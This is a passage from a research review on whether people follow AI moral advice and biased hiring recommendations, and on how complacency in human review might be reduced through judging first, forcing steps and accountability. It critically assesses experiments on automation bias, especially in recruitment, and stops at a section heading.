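Neither experiment tested advice to lie for money. Maier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Babin and Chauhan in which people playing economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it than after receiving AI advice. So the die-roll result may not hold for every kind of moral decision.

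### Reasons and social pressure

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's influence with the pressure of a group. At the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank, 165 people answered 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several. A control group answered without any influence, so the researchers knew what people normally said. Participants in the other groups heard other answers before giving their own, and those answers went against common moral opinion in 12 of the dilemmas.

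One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. A second group believed they were hearing an AI, but an assistant was playing recordings in a robotic voice. A third group heard the same supposed AI add a sentence or two of justification, such as "option B preserves more lives".

The researchers scored how far people's answers were from full conformity, so a lower score means more influence. The scores were 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The first two scores did not differ significantly, but the AI that gave no reasons had clearly less influence than either the human group or the other AI.

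The human group and the AI seem to have influenced people in different ways. Participants answered both aloud and on a private form. On the video call, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, which suggests that people often went along with the group without believing what they said. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% differed. Venerina and colleagues conclude that reasons from an AI may change people's minds more deeply and for longer. The private answers make a real change of mind plausible, but nobody questioned the participants again to see whether it lasted.

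It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI. No group received reasons from a single human adviser, and the six actors gave none, so a human adviser giving the same one-sentence arguments might have been just as persuasive. With only about 41 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the human group and the group whose AI gave reasons.

Reasons may have mattered here but not in the trolley experiment because participants in that experiment read only one piece of advice, while those in Moscow heard strange answers repeatedly. In interviews, some of the Moscow participants who had received no reasons called the AI a "soulless machine" or assumed that its training was incomplete. People can give an adviser the benefit of the doubt after one odd recommendation, but after several, they start to see a missing explanation as a fault. If that is right,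 reasons should matter a good deal at work, where managers use the same software every day. A sentence about how health records improve retention could keep a manager from concluding that the software is broken.

### When the machine is the boss

The four experiments on AI supervisors mentioned earlier, with 1,701 participants, did find that people followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI than from a person. In the first, participants played an HR officer who had to recommend a pay cut for an assistant. After they proposed a figure, their supervisor told them to make the cut much larger because the assistant was a single parent and would probably miss more work. In the last, participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus, and the supervisor told them to keep it low for a similar reason.

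Xu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors*, found that people also followed an AI supervisor less than a human one when it advised them to do something good, such as volunteer or donate part of a bonus. They ran six experiments and some pilot studies, with 1,642 people in all. So the results above may not mean that people are more ethically alert when a machine gives the orders.

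Both sets of experiments measured how far people moved from their own first figure towards the supervisor's. A score of 100% means they adopted the supervisor's figure, and a higher score means they went past it. The table gives the results of six comparisons.

| What the supervisor asked for | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A larger pay cut for a single parent | 31% | 24% |
| A low bonus for a single parent | 40% | 29% |
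| Environmental volunteering | 67% | 34% |
| Walking to raise money for charity | 64% | 45% |
| A donation to a colleague in hardship | 102% | 67% |
| A donation for a colleague's sick child | 72% | 47% |

People gave less weight to both good and bad requests when they came from an AI rather than a human supervisor, which suggests that an AI supervisor has less authority. If people had been judging the AI's requests more ethically, they should have resisted the bad ones but followed the good ones at least as readily as a human's. No single experiment has tested good and bad requests side by side, so this conclusion rests on comparing studies whose scenarios also differ in other ways. It is still the simplest explanation of both results.

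Xu and colleagues also found evidence that people may follow a human boss more than an AI one because they care more about the human's opinion of them. In one experiment, they told some participants that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including their donation to disaster relief. These participants moved 72% of the way towards a human's advice and 50% towards an AI's. Others were told that the supervisor would evaluate only their work, and for them the difference between human and AI was no longer significant.

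However, a boss's authority doesn't depend only on whether the boss is human. People complied with an AI's request to volunteer more often when it introduced itself by name and in the first person than when it did neither (62% against 42%). In the experiments on unethical instructions, making the AI seem more human had no effect, but people obeyed a human boss no more than the AI when the researchers had described that boss as poor at empathy and planning.

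An obvious weakness of the results on good conduct is that they all concern imaginary donations, steps and hours. It is easy to promise a fictional manager 416 hours of volunteering a year. The experiments on unethical instructions also relied mostly on imagined situations, though the difference remained when participants thought someone would really lose money.

### From employees to managers

A supervisor can withhold a promotion, but the software has no such power over the recruiting manager it advises. For managers, the die-roll experiment may therefore be a closer comparison than the experiments on AI bosses, even though its participants weren't managers either. Its adviser had no power over the participants, and whether the advice came from a person or a machine made no difference. That also fits the disaster relief experiment, where the gap between human and AI mostly disappeared once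 the supervisor stopped evaluating the donation. HR's standing in the company may similarly explain part of the Poznań results.

If a firm counts how often managers override the software and brings up the number in their annual reviews, the software's recommendations begin to work like orders. An AI's weak authority would then offer applicants little protection, because the pressure to comply would come from a person, the director who judges managers by that number.

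People may also follow a machine more than a person when they see it as an expert. In one experiment on ethical decisions, a human or AI expert either advised participants or made the decision. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy but the AI more capable, and accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. They held the AI less responsible than the human, and placed part of the responsibility on its programmers and sellers.

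The claim that only the advice matters is too strong. The source can matter when it has power over the person being advised or seems especially competent, and these two influences may work against each other. A manager who trusts HR's ethics more than the software's could still follow the software because they believe it is better at picking people. The claim is most plausible when the adviser has no power over the person and recommends something that person already wants to do.

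### Can good advice improve conduct?

There is little evidence from real decisions that good advice makes people behave better, even if bad advice makes them behave worse. Honest advice didn't reduce lying in the die-roll experiment, and neither the model nor the human advisers made people more generous with the lottery money.

Good advice had more effect on what people said was right. In the trolley experiment, far fewer participants approved of pushing the stranger after advice against it than after advice in favour. But they gave up nothing by agreeing with that advice. An adviser may change a manager's judgment about health records without changing what the manager does when he or she could lose a good candidate.

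The die-roll experiment may also understate how much honest advice would help in recruitment. Its participants already knew they were supposed to report the true number, so the advice told them nothing new. A busy manager may not know that applicants gave their health information for another purpose, or that an interview question would serve just as well. Software could point this out, though it would help much less with a manager who already knew and wanted the information anyway.

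Such a manager might pay more attention to the advice if someone else could see it. In the disaster relief experiment, people moved 61% of the way towards the recommended donation when they expected the supervisor to evaluate it, and 26% when they didn't. In the punishment experiment, onlookers were harshest on selfish people who had ignored advice to be generous. Participants in the die-roll experiment rolled in private, so they had no such reaction to fear. A recommendation to leave out the health records might therefore work better if the firm kept it on file with the manager's decision, though none of these experiments tested that with managers.

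## Automation complacency: whether managers notice unethical recommendations

All the views so far assume that managers notice when a recommendation raises an ethical question, and most of the experiments made the question obvious. At work, a manager may receive a ranked list of names with no sign that health records were used to produce it. Even conscientious managers won't feel responsible for a breach they don't notice, and they won't need an excuse for it.

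A sense of responsibility therefore protects applicants only if managers look at what they approve, and complacent managers look less.

### How attention moves elsewhere

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency mainly through attention. Applied to the recruiting manager, their account runs as follows:

1. The software makes good proposals for several weeks, and the manager's checks find nothing wrong.
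2. The manager trusts it more and expects the next proposal to be sound as well.
3. Other work is waiting, so the manager turns to things that seem more likely to go wrong, such as an interviewer who keeps cancelling.
4. The manager opens fewer of the pages that list the data behind each proposal, or only skims them.
5. A proposal that misuses private data goes through. The manager doesn't find out, so it looks like one more success.

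The unnoticed fault then adds to the manager's trust. Complacency can grow in this way without any real evidence that the software deserves it.

Complacency gets worse under a heavy workload because other tasks compete for attention. Experience offers little protection. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, both experts and novices became complacent, and practice alone did not eliminate the problem.

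Rare faults also make complacency worse, because a manager who checks only some proposals may never see one. Suppose that one proposal in 100 misuses private data and that the manager opens one in ten at random. About two of every 200 proposals will be faulty, but the manager has an 82% chance of opening none of the faulty ones. Most managers would then honestly report that the software had a clean record. Checking every proposal would solve the problem, but at two minutes a check, finding one fault would take more than three hours on average.

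The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if this took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. The report adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A trouble-free first month could therefore affect how a manager treats the software for a long time.

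Managers who are willing to check recommendations may still miss unethical ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that overseers must be able to detect the relevant cues, and that a poor interface, too little time, or a lack of training can prevent this. If the recruiting software shows only names and scores, even a manager who studies every shortlist carefully will not discover the health records.

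### Faults that leave no visible error

People often discover factual mistakes. If the software recommends a programmer who can't program, the team will find out within weeks, and the manager will probably check the next recommendation more carefully.

An ethical fault may instead increase a manager's trust in the software. Suppose the software uses health records to pick a programmer who turns out to be excellent. The manager now has one more reason to trust it. The applicants it rejected because of an old illness have left the process, probably without learning why, and nobody in the firm sees what happened to them. The manager's experience is valid evidence of the software's skill at prediction, but it contains almost no information about how the software treats people.

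Unequal treatment is also hard to see in a single decision. When two applicants are equally good, a manager can defend choosing either. Only someone who counts the choices over a year will notice that applicants from the same group keep being rejected.

Software can discriminate without using a person's sex or race if it uses something correlated with them. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice this. Participants saw profiles of small-loan applicants and an AI's prediction of whether each would repay on time, then made their own prediction. The researchers had trained the AI to be biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead. In the second case, the AI was less likely to predict on-time repayment for applicants who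 had attended women's colleges.

Some participants also received an explanation showing how much each detail had contributed to the prediction. The researchers didn't mention fairness during the first ten profiles, so they could see what participants noticed unprompted. The explanations helped participants notice the bias when it was based on gender, but not when it was based on the university, apparently because a women's college looked like an ordinary fact about someone's education.

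Participants accepted more of the AI's biased predictions when they were given explanations, whether or not they had noticed that the AI was unfair. When the bias was hidden, telling participants that the AI favoured men and that certain universities were linked to gender helped them recognise the unfairness more often and make more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. A recruiting manager can't expect a list of the AI's reasons to have the same effect without first knowing which of them are proxies for traits such as gender.

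### Choosing from a biased shortlist

The most detailed evidence from hiring comes from Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific and analysed the choices of 528. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version. These four were equally well qualified, as other participants had confirmed by rating their work histories. The fifth candidate's experience suited a different job, and he was included to hide the study's purpose and identify inattentive participants.

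The candidates' names and the student and community groups on their CVs indicated their race. Eight of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. Wilson and colleagues call these high-status and low-status jobs.

Each participant completed four scenarios. The first had no AI recommendations. The other three came in random order, with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral recommendations named one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased ones named every candidate of one race and none of the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, then copied or reversed those rates. They simulated all the recommendations, which let them control the bias exactly.

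The researchers excluded scenarios in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate or an error had changed the proportion of recommendations for each group, which left 1,526 scenarios. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked two white candidates and one non-white candidate, rather than the reverse.

| AI recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
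|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | Equal treatment | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI was moderately biased, the bias in their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias slightly, by 9 to 15 percentage points. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". This may understate the problem, since most people also followed the most obvious bias in the experiment.

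The 90% figure is easy to misread because participants had to pick three people, so they always included someone from each group. The effect on candidates was still large. Without AI, each qualified candidate for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of an interview. When recommendations were severely biased towards white candidates, the figures imply that a white candidate had about a 95% chance and a non-white candidate about a 55% chance.

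The experiment shows that people reproduce a biased recommendation, but it is less clear that they failed to notice the bias. Each participant saw each level of bias only once, which gave them little chance to recognise a pattern. They may also have used the recommendation to break a tie. With four equally good candidates for three places, following the AI was no worse for the employer than any other choice. The AI never recommended a weak white candidate over a strong Black one, and the result might have been quite different if it had.

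Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor in a questionnaire afterwards had followed them. For high-status jobs, severe bias towards non-white candidates reduced these participants' chance of favouring white candidates by about 45 points. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have recognised and resisted a familiar kind of prejudice but mistaken an unfamiliar one for a judgment of merit. The questionnaire analysis was exploratory, but it fits an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, in which people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias.

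The participants were members of an online panel, though some press accounts describe them as hiring managers. The largest group (39%) said they had "a small amount" of experience in hiring or managing people. Experience made no detectable difference to their choices, which gives slight support for applying the result to managers. But someone who has hired a little differs from a professional with a reputation to protect, and no one in the experiment had to work with the people they chose.

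### Taking a bias test first

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the other half took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can, and their speed indicates how strongly they link each race with high or low status. Employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

People who took the test first made less stereotyped choices. They favoured Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percentage points more often than people who took the test afterwards, and Asian candidates for low-status jobs about 13 points less often. The University of Washington summarises this as a 13% drop in bias.

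That claim is too strong for the evidence. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The test also seems to have changed how far people followed stereotypes, while Wilson and colleagues report no significant change in how closely people followed the AI. Following stereotypes less does not always mean following the AI less. If software favours Black candidates for a management job, for example, a person who moves away from the stereotype moves closer to the software's bias.

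The reason the test helped is also uncertain. People's scores did not predict their choices, so the test may have worked simply by reminding them that race could influence a decision. If so, a single sentence at the top of the shortlist might work as well. A reminder about race would probably do little to help applicants whose health records the software had used, since the manager would be watching for a different problem.

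### Recruiters with better and worse software

Wilson and colleagues recorded what people chose but not how carefully they looked. An earlier experiment, reported in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, measured effort. Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software engineering post, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

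Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an algorithm that they were told was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. They first reviewed 12 practice applications with feedback, four without AI and eight with it, and then 32 more without feedback. The table gives approximate results for those 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

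| Algorithm's stated accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' decisions were correct | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The clearest result is that recruiters who expected more mistakes spent about 50% longer on each application, as the attention account predicts. The extra time seemed to shrink during the session, from about 12 seconds per application in the first half to 8 in the second, so managers who start out wary of new software may not stay wary for long.

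The effect on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the worse algorithm made slightly more correct decisions than those with the better one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). They also scored higher on a measure that gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later article on the experiment, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the worse algorithm outperformed the others. Those claims fit the finding on time far better than the finding on accuracy.

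Even the finding on effort depends on how one measures it. The recruiters had to click to open each section of an application, and those with the worse algorithm spent longer but did not open significantly more sections. They may have thought harder about roughly the same information, or hesitated over whether to trust the algorithm.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters with the better algorithm read that the firm was "very pleased" with it and that it had made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "pleased" and "some". Collins suspects that people responded to the words and not to the numbers. If so, the wording made recruiters less attentive, not the quality of the software, and a firm could keep its managers more alert by describing good software more modestly. Collins also doubts that the accuracy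 result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. No one appears to have published a direct replication.

### Do professionals check more?

More recent research gives some reason to doubt that complacency is as common at work as in experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker among professionals doing tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested such professionals.

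This is hard to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts become complacent too. The two reviews cover different experiments, and the newer one includes only a handful with professionals, so neither refutes the other. But it is a reason for caution about the Wilson result in particular, which comes from paid online participants who had four minutes per decision.

Expertise may also protect people on some questions but not others. A recruiter with ten years' experience can tell when the software has overrated a weak CV, but may know little about where the software's data came from or which details stand in for sex or ethnicity. On those questions, an experienced manager may be no better placed than a member of the public.

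*Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, found that some who felt overwhelmed by data took back control by relying on gut feeling and on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture. These recruiters were not complacent, but judgments of "fit" are a well-known source of unintentional bias, so their independence may have made hiring less fair. A firm that counted overrides as a sign of vigilance would still have rated them highly.

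Many of the recruiters also believed that AI reduced bias. One wanted to get "past the biases of my recruiters". That belief may sometimes be correct, but it gives managers a reason not to look for bias in the software, so even a manager who checks everything else could become complacent about fairness. Interviews can't show how common either reaction is.

### Complacency or reasonable trust?

Following a system that is usually right is often sensible, just as people rely on spreadsheet totals without recalculating each one. If the software's judgment is better than the manager's, a manager who checks less and agrees more will make better decisions, so a high rate of agreement isn't evidence of complacency.

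In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the better algorithm made correct decisions 74% of the time, but would have reached about 85% by always following it. Collins points out that, on this measure, they relied on the algorithm too little. They departed from it on about 26 of every 100 applications, and the averages imply that they were right on roughly 8 of those and wrong on 18. The same calculation for the worse algorithm implies that recruiters caught almost all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe given that recruiters were right only 72% of the time unaided. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how well recruiters spotted errors.

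Dell'Acqua's theoretical model shows how a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions, because checking less can be reasonable for the recruiter but bad for the employer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and careful checking always gives the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.2. Checking is then worth 0.8. If the algorithm is right 75% of the time, following it is worth only 0.75, so the recruiter checks and makes no mistakes. If its accuracy rises to 85%, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 15 decisions in 100 wrong. The weak point is the assumption that checking always works, which was plainly untrue in the experiment.

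Managers have more reason to check a recommendation when the possible fault is ethical. An algorithm's record of predicting mathematical ability gives them no reason to trust that it obtained its data fairly. A mistake would also harm applicants, and a recruiter who weighs only the effort of checking against a bonus for good hires ignores that harm. Collins is probably right that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks, but doing so in recruitment would also remove someone who might have noticed the health records.

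To tell complacency from reasonable trust, researchers would have to observe how managers review recommendations as well as what they decide. Review time is the easiest measure to record but the hardest to interpret, since a quick decision may come from skill and a slow one from confusion. It is more useful to record which information managers opened. For example, if managers have to click to open the page listing the software's data, researchers can see who did.

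They would also need to plant faults by basing some proposals on health records or a proxy for sex and keeping the rest sound. Suppose a manager approves one of the proposals based on health records. If the manager never opened the data page, they didn't check. If they opened it but can't say afterwards what was on it, they looked without taking it in. If they remember the health records and approved the proposal anyway, inattention wasn't the problem, so a better interface wouldn't help.

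The sound proposals matter as much as the faulty ones, because a manager who rejects everything will catch every fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a problem for signal detection theory, which separates the ability to recognise a fault from the readiness to report one. The usual measure of ability is

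d′ = z(share of faulty proposals rejected) − z(share of sound proposals rejected),

where z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Imagine two managers who each reject 8 of 10 faulty proposals. One also rejects 5 of the 90 sound ones and scores about 2.4. The other rejects 60 of them and scores about 0.4, which is not much better than guessing. A study that reported only the faults they caught would rate them equally.

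Even these measures can't fully establish complacency, because a manager might have good reasons for not opening the data page. To test for this, researchers could weaken those reasons halfway through the study, either by telling managers that the vendor has started buying data from a new supplier or by letting them discover a planted fault. Managers whose trust was reasonable should start opening the page again, at least for a while, and complacent managers would carry on as before.

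The planted faults would have to be rare, or participants would learn to expect them and be more alert than they would be at work. If only one proposal in 50 is faulty, a manager who reviews 100 will see just two faulty ones, so researchers would need many managers to measure anything precisely, which makes such a study expensive. Dell'Acqua recorded time and clicks, but in a task with no ethical fault to find. Wilson and colleagues did include an ethical fault, but they recorded only the choices.

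## The case for active human evaluation

If managers miss unethical recommendations because they have stopped looking, an obvious remedy is to make them look. Supporters of active evaluation think it takes more than a human presence to protect ethical conduct: evaluation must make the manager look for the ethical issue, form a view of it and take responsibility for the decision. A recruiting manager who discovers the health records may still approve the shortlist if they have no view on whether the firm may use those records, or if they regard the decision as the software's.

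A person can give final approval with a click without actively evaluating the decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement in public bodies, where the system gives its assessment first and an official then presses one button to confirm it or another to modify it. The official never has to state their own judgment. With RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, officials reportedly disagree only 3.2% of the time. They may often agree after careful thought, but we can't tell from which button they press.

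It also isn't enough to give people the evidence and tell them that the system makes mistakes. In an early experiment for NASA, which Skitka reports in *Automation*, 40 students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. The experiment measured accuracy rather than ethical judgment, and the students were busy keeping the aircraft on course. But a manager with a full inbox and a data page one click away is in much the same position.

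### Judging before seeing the recommendation

People tend to anchor on the first assessment they see and adjust too little from it. A manager who has already written "interview" beside an applicant's name has their own judgment to weigh against the software's "reject".

Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half of the participants gave their judgment before they saw the rating. The others saw the rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

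This result is weaker support for judging first than it appears, because it compares people who had not yet seen the wrong advice with people who had. Defendants and job applicants are affected by the decision people make after seeing the advice. By then, only 43% of those who had judged first gave the right verdict, compared with 34% of those who saw the rating first, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, had a similar result. Judging first produced better judgments until the AI's rating appeared. After that, 31% of one group and 30% of the other were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

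Few people adopted the AI's answer outright. The figures from the first experiment imply that 32 of the 74 people who judged first settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between the witnesses and the AI. Similarly, a recruiting manager might decide that health records are off limits but, after seeing the software's proposal, agree to use them only to separate the closest candidates. That compromise would still breach the applicants' privacy.

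Both experiments measured accuracy, counting a verdict as right if it matched the witness statements. An earlier judgment might hold up better when it concerns an ethical rule, though the experiments didn't test this. It is reasonable to revise an estimate of guilt after a second opinion, but the software's use of health records is no evidence that applicants agreed to it.

Agudo and colleagues suggest a larger change, in which the person decides first, the AI then gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee examines any disagreement. Managers would be more likely to keep their first judgment, because someone else would see if they changed it.

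### Steps that force reflection

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, intuitive decisions and make people think. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

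The best-known test with AI is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. The rest had no AI. The table shows how well the 199 participants in the analysis picked the ingredient to remove.

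| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, as people seem to have rejected more bad suggestions but also a few good ones. Judging from the averages, people with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately.

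For a task about food, that is too little benefit to justify the effort. The effort may be more worthwhile in recruitment, where a manager loses an hour by wrongly questioning a sound shortlist but may expose applicants' medical histories by accepting a bad one. An employer could sensibly accept some unnecessary questioning to prevent a few breaches. But this experiment also measured accuracy, so we can't infer from it how many breaches a forcing step would prevent.

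The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from each other. This is odd if the benefit comes from forming a view, since only one of them required people to state a view before seeing the suggestion. A pause may be enough to start some people thinking, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the steps.

Both experiments used a simulated AI, so the age of the technology matters less than it would in a test of a particular model. But neither simulation could respond to a manager's objections. A current system can generate fluent justifications for its shortlist, and Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) cite research in which explanations failed because people lacked the motivation or ability to engage with them. A fluent explanation could also make a pause less useful by giving the manager an answer to every doubt.

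A simpler approach is to warn people. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports experiments in which a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, whichever type of error the AI made. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, so these experiments also tested accuracy rather than ethical judgment. In the loan experiment described earlier, a specific warning about gender and universities helped people recognise unfairness they would otherwise have missed. Forcing steps make people think harder about whatever question they are answering. If that question is "Who will stay longest?", thinking harder may make a manager even more tempted to use the health records. To protect applicants' privacy, the step has to include a question about it.

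### Written reasons and accountability

A manager who has to write down a reason for a decision must at least find one. While writing, the manager may notice that "the software ranked her 140th" is a weak reason and that "she was ill in 2023" is a worse one, even if nobody else reads the note.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews older research on accountability, in which people who expected to justify their views to someone who disagreed either changed their position or thought about the matter in a more complex way. The benefits were greatest when people knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves and did not know what their audience thought.

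Managers usually know what the person reviewing their decision wants. If the director wants a vacancy filled by Friday, the manager can write a justification that will please him or her. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, similarly note that people who anticipate a third party's preferences sometimes make worse decisions. It would be harder to tailor a justification to a reviewer with no interest in filling the post.

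Two early experiments on accountability and automation had conflicting results, and both measured accuracy rather than ethical judgment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors, according to Wilkins. But *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's extra demand may have added little. Careful people may also both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking.

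Telling people that they are responsible seems to do less. *Check the box!* (2023) looked for ways to reduce automation bias when people preselect job applicants with AI, and found that how intensively they checked affected the quality of their decisions. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that, in hiring, emphasising users' responsibility for the final decision didn't help, but showing ratings on several factors instead of a single score from zero to five did. The outcome measured was the quality of the selection, not respect for applicants' privacy. Still, the result casts doubt on whether reminding managers of their responsibility will make them review carefully. Unlike separate ratings, a reminder doesn't show them what to examine.

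The accountability research closest to ethics does not involve algorithms. Mendoza School of Business describes a study of favouritism, which breaks the norm of equal treatment. People who are accountable at first may avoid favouring a friend, but tend to reverse that decision once they are no longer accountable. People who are not accountable at first may favour the friend and keep doing so after they become accountable. If the same is true of algorithmic recommendations, bad habits may persist in a firm that lets managers use new software freely for six months before introducing reviews. The firm would do better to start with reviews and keep them.

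### Complacency among service employees

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on accountability. In six experiments, 1,370 participants imagined doing service jobs such as answering customers or preparing advertising. All 160 participants in one of the experiments worked in retail.

Le and Kunz measured complacency with a questionnaire and planted errors in the AI's output to see who would accept them. In the first experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothes shop. One post falsely stated that the shop was open 24 hours a day, and another promised free shipping on all orders. Some participants had to check the posts thoroughly, submit them to a manager and justify their decisions. The others only had to do a basic check before the posts went straight to the client.

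In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent. More complacent people were more likely to accept the planted errors. In the first three experiments, each extra point on the complacency scale went with 40–75% higher odds of accepting an error. Among the retail workers, years of experience made no significant difference to complacency.

The instructions changed how accountable people felt, but the main analyses relate complacency to that feeling rather than comparing the groups given different instructions. These analyses have the same weakness as the finding about pilots, because conscientious people may feel accountable and check carefully whatever their instructions. Accountability was also not significantly related to accepting errors once the analysis controlled for complacency. In a summary for practitioners, Kunz and Le call the absence of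 accountability "the primary driver" of complacency. The experiments make that plausible, but a firm can't infer from them how many errors announcing a review would prevent.

The accountable version also combined thorough checking, a manager's review and a duty to justify decisions. Any one of these could have produced the effect, so the experiments don't show what a written justification adds alone.

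In an experiment about a customer's refund, some participants read a detailed procedure and were told that they had several other urgent tasks. Unexpectedly, feeling unaccountable was clearly linked to complacency only in this group. Complacency rose by an estimated 0.37 points for each point of accountability lost. In the other three groups, the estimate was 0.14 points or less and was not statistically significant. A heavy workload alone did not make people more complacent.

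This suggests that accountability helps most where checking is hardest, so it could help overworked recruiters. But the participants only imagined being busy, and they still had time to check a refund form. A manager with five interviews that afternoon may not have time to check, however accountable they feel.

Working in a team weakened checking too. More complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's output when they believed that their work depended on colleagues, but complacency made no significant difference when they worked alone. Kunz and Le think people assume that somebody else will catch the error, and advise firms to make one named person responsible for checking. In recruitment, the HR department, the manager and the interview panel could each assume that another had asked about the health records.

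All of these experiments measured factual accuracy, though some of the errors would have been unfair to someone. In the last one, an AI-written letter blamed a customer's home power supply for a fault that probably came from the television. Sending it could have deprived the customer of a valid warranty claim. Le and Kunz counted this as a failure to spot incorrect information and didn't ask whether participants recognised the unfairness.

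### Answering for the result or for the process

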